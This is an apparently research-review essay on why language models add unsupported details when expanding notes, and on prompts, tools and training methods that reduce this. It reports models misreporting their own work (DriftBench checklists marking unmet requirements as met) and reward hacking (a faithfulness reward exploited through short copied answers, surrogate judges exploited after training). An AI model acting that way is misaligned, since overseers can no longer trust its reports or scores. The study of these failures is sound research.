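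Other researchers treat detail as a separate bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines "concreteness" bias as a preference for specifics such as numbers and technical terms. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a "completeness" bias towards more comprehensive answers, even when the extra information isn't needed. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models also tend to prefer many vague claims to a few specific ones. The preferences for specifics and for vague claims would both reward additions, such as "Friday morning" and "We are doing everything we can".

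Fuller answers are not necessarily better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical questions, found that the answers preferred in comparisons were systematically longer but not reliably safer.

There is less evidence that this preference changes what models write. *FLAME* (2024) reports that the usual reward in reinforcement learning favours longer, more detailed answers and tends to make models produce more false claims. But *FLAME* measures factual accuracy about the world, and a model could become more accurate about famous people while still inventing heaters that a user's notes don't mention. It is reasonable to infer that the preference also affects how models expand notes, but this has not been established.

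To separate the effect of length from that of content, a researcher would need four boiler notices: a short and a long version, each with and without additions such as heaters and a repair date. The long notice without additions could use conventional phrases, such as thanking residents for their patience. Length would explain raters' choices if they preferred both long notices equally, and the additions would explain them if raters preferred the notices with additions at either length. The researcher could then train models on those choices and count the additions in their expansions.

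### Alignment training

*Alignment training* is the fine-tuning and preference training that make a model helpful and discourage harmful answers. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether it also changes how models report a source. They built 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words each. The documents in a pair share a template, but one reports a claim that the model accepts and the other a conflicting claim. Each presents its claim as the conclusion of a large study.

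The models had to summarise every document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it also included a clearly separate disclaimer. The main measure, the *FaithGap*, is the share of faithful summaries for accepted claims minus the share for conflicting ones. It was positive for every aligned model, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The researchers also traced the gap through successive stages of training for four publicly available models, including these three:

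| Model | FaithGap after supervised fine-tuning | FaithGap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

A final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers did little to close the gap, which was 23.2 points for the finished 8B Tulu model and 31.4 for the 70B one.

The errors also became harder to notice. On safety topics, the share of faithful summaries from Tulu 3 70B fell from 90.9% to 36.3% after DPO, while the share that reversed the claim without warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

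Zahraei and colleagues then trained their own models with and without safety examples. Removing the examples improved faithfulness on safety topics by 2.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 7.5 points after DPO. But it reduced the overall gap after DPO only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so safety examples account for little of it. Changing the preference pairs to favour faithful summaries roughly halved the gap. This suggests that the choice of pairs matters a great deal, though it doesn't show whether another training method would have the same effect with the original pairs.

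These results mainly concern distortions and omissions, which Zahraei and colleagues distinguish from invented content. But some of the failures do include additions. For example, a model might insert a word such as "falsely" or follow the summary with its own correction.

There was almost no gap on subjective topics, where models had no confident belief. A model is unlikely to have a firm belief about why a particular boiler failed, so this mechanism probably doesn't explain the faulty pump. It is more relevant to notes that conflict with what the model has learned. If the manager had written "use ovens for heat", a model might drop the advice, reverse it or add a useful warning about carbon monoxide.

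The Tulu and OLMo versions are public, so a researcher could give each one the same ordinary notes and count the additions. A rise after DPO would suggest that preference training contributes to them, but the researcher would also need to check whether the expansions had simply become longer.

### Length

A model has more chances to depart from its source when it writes a long text, and the departures may not be evenly spread. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had GPT-4o mini summarise a Wikipedia text of about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in roughly 50, 200 and 800 words. The 800-word summaries became markedly less faithful to the source towards the end.

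They then tested four models on sources of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and divided each summary into fifths. In long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, the last fifth was less faithful than the average of the other four at all eight source lengths, by 3.3 to 11.8 points. At the longest source length, its faithfulness scores from the first fifth to the last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Mistral 7B was an exception, with a less faithful last fifth at only two of the eight lengths.

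The scoring may exaggerate the decline because it compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time. A closing sentence that combines several points could score poorly even if the whole source supports it. But the scores of human-written summaries, measured the same way, dipped in the middle and recovered by the end, so a late decline is not inevitable in summaries.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models gradually attend more to what they have already written and less to the source. Llama's attention had shifted this way by the final sentence, while Mistral's stayed about the same. The evidence is correlational, and the detailed comparison covers only two models.

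Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, blamed a shortage of reliable facts for the errors in biographies that GPT-4o wrote from memory. The amount of preceding text did not affect the accuracy of new text, but accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. This explanation fits Yang and colleagues' summaries less well, because a long article still contains many unused facts when the summary ends.

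Length explains additions to short notes very well. The boiler notes fill about 30 words, and after that the model can only repeat itself, use conventional phrases or add something. But length can't explain every addition, because the faulty pump appears in the first sentence of the notice, long before the manager's points run out.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about where additions appear. If models add content because they run out of points, doubling the number of notes should make the additions start later in the text. If they lose track of the source as they write, additions should become more frequent after about the same number of words, regardless of the number of notes. Researchers could test this by having models expand five, ten and twenty notes to the same length and recording where each addition occurs.

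### Facts the notes leave out

A request is *underspecified* when it lacks facts the finished text would normally contain, such as the time of the engineer's visit. The model can guess the time, ask for it or leave it out.

Li and colleagues describe open-ended writing as a task in which one input can lead to many outputs with different meanings. Any of those outputs may be acceptable for a story. The note "Engineer Fri" could also be expanded into a notice of a morning visit or an afternoon visit, but at most one of these matches the booking.

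Training on backtranslated pairs probably encourages models to guess. The answer in each pair is a finished text whose author knew the facts, so the data contains many answers that give details such as a time of day, and few examples where the right response is to ask a question or leave a gap. This is an inference from how developers build the data, since none of the studies of backtranslated data measured whether it makes models less likely to ask.

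The evidence that missing facts lead to invention is stronger. In Mohammadi's tests with planted gaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled most of the gaps by default but none when told to use only the supplied material, so the gaps didn't force it to invent.

Renze's memoir is closer to expanding notes. GPT-5.4 did slightly better there with relevant excerpts from the records, but it was also told to stay within them, so the extra facts may not fully explain the improvement.

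In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes added claims even though the input was sufficient and the prompt forbade additions, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation either.

A simple experiment could test how much the gaps in ordinary notes lead models to invent details. The researcher would add one missing fact at a time, such as "engineer Fri 9am", and keep the request and length the same. If the model stopped inventing a time and added nothing in its place, the missing fact was probably the cause. If it invented the engineer's name or a repair date instead, a general tendency to add detail would be a better explanation.

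## Reducing additions through instructions and drafting tools

People who use a finished model cannot change its training, but they can change the request, give the model more material or check the draft. Every measure has a cost and a typical way of failing:

| Measure | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A general ban on additions | Stiff or incomplete text | Promises, advice or opinions that the model does not treat as facts |
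| A list of permitted additions | The writer has to foresee what the text needs | Additions of a kind that the list does not mention |
| A marked blank for a missing fact | The writer has to fill or delete it | The text goes out with the blank still in it |
| Questions before writing | Time, and less careful checking afterwards | Questions that the notes already answer |
| More source material | Finding and sharing it | Details that the writer left out on purpose |
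| Marking each addition | Reading time | The writer accepts everything |
| A second pass that deletes additions | Loss of content the writer wanted | Recall falls |

### Saying what the model may add

The simplest instruction is a general ban, such as "do not add facts". Instructions like this stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from filling the gaps in Mohammadi's questions, but they did not fully prevent additions in the longer texts that He and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write.

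A ban on added facts also doesn't define what counts as a fact. "We expect hot water back the same day" is a forecast, "please turn off your radiators" is an instruction, and "our excellent contractor" is an opinion. A model could add all three and still follow "do not add facts" literally. But a strict reading of "use only what is in the notes" would rule out a greeting, which the manager probably wants.

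A specific list avoids both problems:

> Write this up as a notice to residents. You may add a greeting, a sign-off and one sentence about the inconvenience. Do not add causes, times, forecasts, offers, instructions or opinions. If the notes do not fill a page, write less.

Under this request, the model may write "We know how inconvenient this is" but may not add the pump, the morning visit, the same-day repair or the heaters. The request's last sentence matters because a request can contain contradictory instructions. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, asked models for minimal edits but also told them to rewrite the whole essay at a similar length.

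The evidence for lists is indirect. Kaliutau's checklist made judge models much better at rejecting altered passages, but those models were only checking text. A researcher could compare a list with a general ban by expanding the same notes under each instruction, and again with no rule, then counting the additions by type. The counts would show whether a list reduces additions overall or just shifts them to types not on the list.

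### Rules that a model can repeat but not follow

A model can restate an instruction correctly and still break it. Kruthof (2026) measured this in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* with DriftBench, a test in which models develop research proposals over several turns. Each of its 38 briefs has five to eight firm requirements and a list of banned moves. In the pressure version, the user keeps asking for more over six turns, with prompts such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, the model restates the brief's requirements in a separate call.

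The restatements were almost perfect, but many of the final proposals did not fully meet the requirements. The table gives the share of pressure runs in which a model restated the requirements correctly and still departed from at least one:

| Model | Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
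| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The range of 8% to 99% therefore combines results from two judges, one much stricter than the other. Most of the departures were also small. With Opus as judge, 91% of the runs counted in the table had stretched a requirement without clearly breaking it. Opus may have been too lenient, though, because people who checked 486 requirements found 27 outright violations where an automatic judge found none. Human raters found at least one violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

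Reminders helped only some models. When Kruthof had models review the brief after the second and fourth turns, the rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen but only from 93% to 92% for Llama, and it stayed at 25% for Gemini Pro. The models' own checklists did not help. In their final checklists, the five commercial models listed 229 requirements they had not met, but marked 223 of them as met and flagged none as a problem.

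The users in this test kept asking for more, so the rates don't apply to a single request to expand some notes. They are more relevant to a manager who gets a plain notice and asks the model to make it warmer, then more reassuring. By the third version, the model could easily have added the same-day repair again. Starting again from the notes with a better request is safer than continuing to revise a draft. The manager should also compare the final version with the notes, because asking the model whether it followed them is not a reliable check.

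### Developers' own rules

Developers also give their models standing rules, which matter most when the user hasn't mentioned additions. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to follow explicit instructions and reasonably address implied intent "without overstepping". Users can override this default, but only explicitly. The Spec's advice to be creative, which includes the bakery example, has less authority, and context alone can override it. A user who writes "use only these notes" has therefore overridden the advice to be creative.

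One of the Spec's examples suggests how to handle a gap in someone's notes. A user asks for type annotations in code that may contain a bug. In a chat, the approved answer adds the annotations, leaves the possible bug alone and mentions it below the code. If the output goes straight into another program, the model makes the requested change without comment. For the boiler notes, the chat approach would mean leaving the repair time out of the notice and telling the manager separately that it is missing.

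The Spec allows more additions in plans than in finished text. When a user asks for a business trip to London, the approved answer assumes non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, neither of which the user mentioned, and asks for confirmation before booking anything. OpenAI expects models working as agents to fill in some details themselves while controlling the effects of their actions. An agent that emails notices directly to residents would need a stricter rule, since the manager might never see the draft.

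OpenAI has since updated the Spec twice. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 version clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Neither update's summary mentions a change to the rule on overstepping.

Models don't always follow these rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the whole Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models tested, graded the responses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking was almost 30 points in the section that contains the overstepping rule, but that section also covers accuracy and creativity.

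Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgement. Claude is meant to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and Anthropic said when announcing the document that it generally prefers giving reasons to setting specific rules, which it keeps mainly for high-stakes behaviour. Claude therefore has to judge whether a manager who wants a notice also wants it to include a repair time. Claude uses the constitution to help create training data, including rankings of possible responses, but Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the document.

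### Leaving a blank

If a text seems to need a fact that the notes don't contain, the model can leave a marked space for it:

> We are sorry that the boiler failed on Tuesday night. All 14 flats are without hot water. An engineer will come on Friday. [REPAIR TIME: say when you expect hot water back, or delete this line.] If you have problems, please call Dana.

If the manager forgets to fill in a bracketed blank, the mistake is embarrassing but much easier to spot than an invented time, and a program can search for brackets before the notice goes out. The blanks also show the manager what residents are likely to ask.

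The wording around a blank can itself add a claim. "We expect hot water back by [time]" commits the manager to a forecast and leaves only the hour open. A manager who had avoided the subject on purpose might fill in the time because the sentence looks unfinished. A separate line for the blank is better because the manager can delete it without rewriting anything.

Blanks left for missing details complicate the scoring. A model could avoid additions, and so get perfect precision, by leaving ten blanks in a short notice, but the writer would then have to complete it. Evaluators should count blanks separately and record how many the writer fills and how many they delete.

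### Asking before writing

A model can ask the user for a missing fact before writing anything, but models have often failed to ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When asked only to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

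The gap is partly misleading, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current assistants ask more often. Still, giving the models relevant background passages made them even less likely to ask, although the passages didn't settle what the user meant. A user's notes might have the same effect by making a request look complete.

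*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked about ambiguous language, and that reasoning models were more inclined to ask than other models. When people did ask, they usually acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing. A writing assistant could likewise write the plain notice and then ask whether the manager wants to give a repair time.

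Users like being asked questions, but it can make them less careful. In an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them answered two questions before each recommendation. Each participant received three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

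The people who answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They also spent less time reviewing the answers, requested fewer changes and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted a professional to install the lock, then respect that preference but miss the one-week deadline.

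The questions also made the recommendations more personal, so Zheng and colleagues cannot tell how much of the effect came from the exchange itself. There is still a risk for notes, because a manager who has just told the model that the engineer is coming at nine may check the time in the notice and miss the promise of hot water in the next sentence.

Every question also takes time, and the user may not know the answer. Under OpenAI's rules, models should avoid unnecessary or trivial questions. When expanding notes, it is sensible to ask for a missing fact only if the text would fail without it. Residents can manage without the cause of the breakdown, so the model should leave it out. If the notes said "call Dana" and residents didn't have Dana's number, the model would have good reason to ask for it.

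### Giving the model more material

Another approach is to give the model a record that contains the missing details. *NoTeeline* (Huq, Samee and colleagues, 2025) describes an early tool of this kind, built on GPT-4 Turbo. The user types short notes while watching a video, and the tool expands each one using the transcript from that moment and a few examples of the user's writing.

In a 12-person study, participants wrote 47.0% less text and spent 43.9% less time when their notes were expanded for them than when they wrote them in full. Eleven preferred the expanded notes to automatically generated notes and summaries. Four said the expansions could be wordy or redundant.

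An automatic detector found the expansions factually consistent with the video 93.2% of the time, but this does not measure whether they were faithful to the notes. One participant typed only "met", and the tool wrote that the Metropolitan Museum of Art is on Fifth Avenue and spans five blocks. Even if the video gave those details, the user had noted neither. Huq and colleagues also compared the expansions with the users' notes, but only by embedding similarity, which averaged 0.58 and cannot show what the tool added.

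In NoTeeline, most such details are permitted additions, since users chose a tool that fills in what they had no time to write. A fair evaluation would score each expansion against the notes alone and then against the notes and transcript together. The difference between the two scores would measure how much of the content came from the video.

When one participant recorded a thought of their own that had no basis in the video, the tool's model asked for the relevant transcript. Huq and colleagues count this as one of four errors in 559 calls. It is an error for a note-taking tool, but the model did not invent a source for the thought.

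The manager could similarly attach the engineer's booking email, so that a time in the notice would have some support. But the email thread might also mention a billing dispute, which the model could add to the notice. Extra material has to contain the right facts, and the request has to say which facts the model may use. Most of the rewritten entries in Renze's memoir audit failed, even with relevant excerpts and an instruction to stay within them.

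### Marking or removing additions

The remaining measures apply after the model has written a draft. A tool can split the draft into claims, compare them with the notes and highlight any that the notes don't support, so the writer can accept or delete each one. NoTeeline has a simpler aid, a button that switches between the original note and its expansion, but users have to find the differences themselves.

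Highlighting should help because people miss many problems on their own. In a pilot for the experiment on clarifying questions, only 6 of 21 people spotted a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, and only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the supporting sources.

A highlighter's accuracy depends on its judge model. If the judge catches 70% of additions and wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, as in the earlier example, the tool would highlight on average 2.8 of the boiler notice's four additions and 0.4 of its four supported claims. The manager might trust the remaining 1.2 additions more because the tool had apparently checked them.

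A second pass can delete the flagged claims automatically. With the same judge, an average notice would keep 3.6 supported claims and 1.2 additions, so precision would rise from 50% to about 75% and recall would fall from 80% to about 72%. This assumes that each edit removes only the unsupported detail, for example deleting "morning" but keeping the engineer's visit.

A separate model that sees only the notes and the draft would probably handle the second pass better, since the DriftBench models checked their own proposals poorly. Even then, the writing model may not fix what the checker finds. When Kruthof had another model point out unmet requirements after each turn, the rate of departures clearly fell for only one of the four models with a reported comparison. That test was small and could have missed modest improvements.

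Automatic deletion also assumes that writers don't want the additions, but some do. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to write five requirements each for a new programming tool. GPT-4o then revised the requirements for clarity and completeness, using information about each person's background. Participants said that 43% of the 130 revisions introduced something they had not stated but considered important. They found factual or logical errors in 5%. In their general comments, nine participants mentioned lost meaning, lost focus or drift from the topic.

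Seeing a point well expressed may have persuaded some participants, and the survey asked directly whether the revision had added something important. Error reports also differed by experience, with the ten experienced participants reporting six errors in 50 revisions and the 16 less experienced ones reporting one error in 80. The revisions may have been worse for experienced participants, or less experienced participants may have noticed fewer mistakes.

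These additions also differ from the ones in the boiler notice because a requirement describes what a person wants, so the person can adopt a new one just by agreeing with it. The manager's approval of a sentence about heaters doesn't make any heaters available. A drafting tool could therefore offer new ideas freely when the text describes wishes or plans, but should leave out unsupported facts unless the writer confirms them.

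One way to keep the useful suggestions is to put them outside the text, as OpenAI's coding example does. Below a notice based only on the notes, the model could write:

> You may also want to say what time the engineer is coming, when you expect hot water back, and whether residents can borrow heaters.

This list reminds the manager of the same topics as the original draft but includes no claims about them. If the manager ignores it, the notice residents receive still contains only what the notes support.

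## Training models to expand notes faithfully

Further training can change what a model does by default, so that writers don't have to repeat an instruction with every request. The training examples are the natural place to start, because a model trained on texts that contain more than their notes learns to add content of its own.

### Repairing the training examples

If the notes are "boiler failed Tue night" and the text is "The boiler failed on Tuesday night because of a faulty pump", a developer can repair the pair in three ways:

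| Repair | The pair afterwards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | None | Fewer and less varied examples |
| Add the missing fact to the notes | "boiler failed Tue night, faulty pump", with the same text | Notes that are fuller than the ones people write |
| Delete the unsupported claim from the text | The same notes, with "The boiler failed on Tuesday night." | Plainer and sometimes abrupt text |

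Dropping pairs does not change the surviving texts, so it does not harm their fluency. But a long text is more likely than a short one to contain an unsupported claim, so a strict filter mostly keeps short texts. He and colleagues accepted a pair only if a claim-by-claim check found no mismatch, except for biographies, where an F1 of 0.9 was enough. They left out creative writing, which contains few checkable claims. Filtering raised the trained model's average precision from 83.3% to 87.6%, and a judge model's rating of how well the texts followed instructions from 3.74 to 3.87 out of 5. The researchers did not measure variety.

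Adding the missing facts to the notes also leaves the original prose unchanged and keeps pairs that a filter would discard. But a model trained only on complete notes sees no examples of writing from notes with gaps, which are the kind that lead models to invent content.

Deleting unsupported claims gives the model that practice. However, a cut can leave a "therefore" that no longer follows from anything, or a paragraph that ends too soon. A developer with thousands of examples will probably use another model to smooth the result. That model may add claims of its own, and its style will spread through the whole dataset. Dušek's cleaned restaurant data shows that better-matched pairs don't have to make a model less fluent, but restaurant descriptions are short and formulaic.

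Whichever repair a developer chooses, the check has to ignore permitted additions such as greetings and thanks. Otherwise the training set will contain none of them, and the model will learn to leave them out of notices.

### The PIC-LM recipe

PIC-LM is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that He and colleagues trained to stay within a supplied list of claims. The recipe has six steps:

1. Collect requests with finished texts, and have a model list the claims in each text. For tasks such as summarising, the claims come from the source document instead.
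2. Keep the pairs in which the text and the claims match. This left 4,407 examples.
3. Fine-tune the model to write each text from its request and claims.
4. Remove some claims at random from each list, and have the fine-tuned model write a new text from the rest.
5. Decide which of the two texts will be the better answer, and put the claims that match it in the prompt.
6. Train the model on these preference pairs.

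Training in step 3 has to stop early. When He and colleagues trained for more than two passes over the data, the model tended to reproduce the original text even after they had removed some of its claims, which left nothing to compare in step 5.

The boiler notes show how a pair works. The full notes produce the 30-word notice, which includes "An engineer will come on Friday." Without "engineer Fri", the model should write a shorter one: "We are sorry that the boiler failed on Tuesday night. All 14 flats are without hot water. If you have problems, please call Dana." These two notices allow two pairings:

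| Notes in the prompt | Better answer | Worse answer | Fault in the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five points | 30-word notice | Shorter notice | It omits the engineer's visit |
| Four points, without "engineer Fri" | Shorter notice | 30-word notice | It adds the engineer's visit |

Both notices are fluent and plausible. Whether the sentence about the engineer is right depends only on the notes, so the model can't pick the better answer by its style. The recipe removes whole claims, though, so the model gets little practice with small additions such as "morning". A developer could provide that practice by removing only "Fri" from "engineer Fri", which would make "on Friday" the addition.

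He and colleagues use only one pairing for each example. Choosing the reduced notes every time would sometimes reward a text that no longer does what the user asked, because the missing claim was essential. They therefore compute a score:

score = σ(average log-probability of the full text − average log-probability of the reduced text)

The original Llama model supplies both averages, which cover only the last few tokens of each text, such as the last 20. The model is given the request but not the claims, on the assumption that it will assign a lower probability to a text that fails to answer the request. If the averages are −1.2 and −1.6, the score is σ(0.4), or about 0.60. A score above the threshold selects the pairing with the full notes, and a lower score selects the pairing with the reduced notes. The threshold was 0.5 for tasks that require every claim and 0.3 for tasks that allow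 the model to select among them.

The score is a rough guide. Both boiler notices end with the same sentence about Dana, so roughly half of the 20 tokens would be identical, and the result would be weak evidence of whether residents need to know about the engineer. GPT-4.1 also preferred the full text in about 80% of cases where the score was above 0.5, but in only 71% of cases where it was above 0.9.

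The last step is a form of direct preference optimisation that corrects for length:

gain of a text = log(its probability now ÷ its probability after step 3) ÷ its number of tokens

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the better text − gain of the worse text))

The loss falls as the better text becomes more likely and the worse text less likely, relative to the model from step 3. The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Without the division by length, a long text could have a large gain just because it has more tokens, which matters here because the reduced text is usually shorter.

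### Results and ablations

The table compares PIC-LM with versions that each lack one part of the recipe. It shows F1 for tasks that require every claim and precision for tasks that only forbid new ones. The last column shows the judge model's rating from 1 to 5.

| Version | F1 | Precision | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 73.6% | 3.75 |
| Supervised training only | 81.9% | 87.6% | 3.87 |
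| Preference training only | 90.4% | 89.0% | 3.83 |
| Both, without the length correction | 89.0% | 90.9% | 3.93 |
| Both, with pairings chosen at random | 90.3% | 92.0% | 3.86 |
| PIC-LM | 91.0% | 93.3% | 3.92 |

Most of the gain in F1 came from training on the preference pairs, which achieved nearly the same result without the supervised stage. The score used to choose pairings contributed much less, since choosing them at random lowered F1 by only 0.7 points. Even that difference may be slightly overstated, because He et al. set the score's thresholds after comparing results on these same measures.

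The task with swapped names inflates the headline improvement, because the original model scored only 23.7% on it and PIC-LM scored 81.0%. Across the other five tasks that require the output to include every claim, average F1 still rose from 78.2% to 93.0%.

After preference training, average precision rose, but the share of texts with no additions fell. In the selective tasks, 57.8% of outputs had perfect precision after supervised training alone, compared with a reported 52.9% after preference training. A manager who wants to send a notice without checking it would care more about this share than about average precision.

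The trained model, PIC-LM, followed instructions slightly better on average, but the original Llama still had the best ratings for simple explanations and for answers to specialists' questions. PIC-LM also had trouble keeping its summaries to 20–25 words.

### Learning from deliberately unfaithful text

PIC-LM's rejected texts usually reflect some version of the notes. Other researchers create rejected texts by inserting errors on purpose.

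*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) fine-tuned a model on half of the data and used the other half to make preference pairs. The better answer in each pair was the human-written text. The worse one was generated by the fine-tuned model, but each token had a fixed probability, α, of coming instead from the original model, which did not see the input. In a boiler notice, for example, the fine-tuned model might write "An engineer will come on Friday" and the original model might add "morning", which was not in the notes.

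Values of α between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. If α is too low, the worse text is almost as good as the better one, and training makes both less likely, which leads to repetitive writing. If α is too high, the worse text has so little to do with the input that the model learns almost nothing from rejecting it.

With Llama 2 7B, SCOPE raised an automatic faithfulness score for descriptions of table cells from 46.4 to 51.9. Five people compared 125 pairs of descriptions and were told to treat a correct but unsupported detail as a fault. They preferred SCOPE's version in 40.0% of cases and the ordinary fine-tuned model's in 15.2%, and judged the rest equal. On BBC news summaries, word overlap with the human-written versions fell from 34.9 to 27.6. This could mean the writing was worse, but human summaries also contain additions, so a more faithful summary may share fewer words with them.

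*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a JPMorgan project, inserted the errors more directly. It replaced names and other details in a good summary with false ones, then reworded one or more sentences to include unsupported material. The table shows how the choice of errors affected a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Faithfulness is the share of statements that GPT-4o judged to be supported.

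| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None inserted | 0.73 |
| False specifics | 0.71 |
| False specifics and one unsupported sentence | 0.77 |
| False specifics and many unsupported sentences | 0.71 |
| Examples of both amounts | 0.74 |

Rejected summaries that contained only false specifics, which are a kind of distortion, did not help. Training helped only when the rejected summaries also contained a modest amount of added content. When most of their sentences were wrong, the model may have learned to recognise the good summary by its style rather than its accuracy. Using one rejected summary per example also worked better than using three.

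These differences are small, and they shrink as models grow. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, preference training raised faithfulness by 0.04 for the smallest model, by 0.02 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and not at all for those with 3 or 7 billion. The larger models already scored above 0.9, so they had less room to improve, but developers cannot assume that the method would help today's largest models.

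### Using supported claims as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several texts for each input, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The score can be the same precision, recall or F1 that researchers use to evaluate models.

The closest published work to a reward for expansion is *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025), in which Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The model wrote three notes for each conversation. GPT-4o extracted the claims in each note and checked them against the conversation, and the resulting F1 score was the reward. Precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%. On a dataset not used in training, precision rose from 88.6% to 90.8% and recall from 65.2% to 69.7%. A variant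 that gave no reward for an F1 below 0.6 reached nearly the same scores in two passes over the data instead of three.

These figures come from the same scoring method that supplied the reward. When GPT-5 compared notes from before and after training, it preferred the new ones for completeness and brevity but was almost evenly split on factuality. However, it counted fewer hallucinated statements in the new notes.

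The reward has to match the task. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for covering a checklist of facts and for the truth of each claim, which suits questions that the model answers from memory. When a model expands notes, the same reward could encourage it to add a true fact about boilers that the manager never mentioned. Rewarding only the final result can make a model's reasoning less faithful. In *GRACE* (2026), training a small model on its task score alone improved that score but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful reasoning steps improved both.

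### How models exploit a faithfulness reward

A model can raise its faithfulness score without becoming more faithful when it writes in its own words. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B answer questions from a set of source passages and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that the passages supported.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
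|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

An "empty" sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. With the plain reward, the model earned a nearly perfect score by writing short, copied answers, but the share of expected answers they contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Each penalty stopped one shortcut and encouraged another. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a similar problem in reasoning, where rewarding each faithful sentence led a model to write correct sentences that contributed nothing.

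Pham and colleagues reward individual sentences. A sentence is rewarded only if the passages support it, the question alone does not, and the model did not copy most of it. Training then compares each sentence with every other sentence written for that question, so an empty sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, this reduced the error rate in the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, and the answers contained 46% more supported sentences of that kind. In a separate check of one model, people found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before.

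This method would need changes to work for notes. It detects copying only in runs of at least five matching words, and "engineer Fri" has only two. It would also give "We know how inconvenient this is" the same minimum credit as the invented heaters, so a model would learn to leave out both.

A reward can fail even if its judge is right about nearly every text that the model writes before training. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, explain this with a simple formula:

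probability after training ∝ probability before × e^(β × reward)

In this formula, β is the strength of the training. Suppose 1% of a model's notices contain a vague promise, and the judge wrongly rates those notices one point higher than honest ones. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of such a notice by e⁵, or about 148, which raises their share to 60%. A developer who checked the judge on 100 notices from the untrained model would have a 37% chance of seeing none with the promise.

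Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore suggest first training a trial model against the judge. People then label a sample of the trial model's texts, with extra weight on the rarer ones, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge before the real training. In their experiments with clinical notes, this reduced exploitation of the judge, but labelling the original model's texts instead did not.

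### A possible reward for expansion

The following reward is a proposal that nobody has tested. It penalises omissions and unrequested additions and ignores permitted ones:

reward = (notes conveyed − w × unrequested additions − w × distortions) ÷ number of notes

The weight w sets the cost of an addition or distortion relative to an omission. With w = 1, several versions of the boiler notice would score as follows:

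| Text | Notes conveyed | Unrequested additions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original notice, with the pump and heaters | 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.0 |
| 30-word notice | 5 of 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 30-word notice with "We know how inconvenient this is" | 5 of 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
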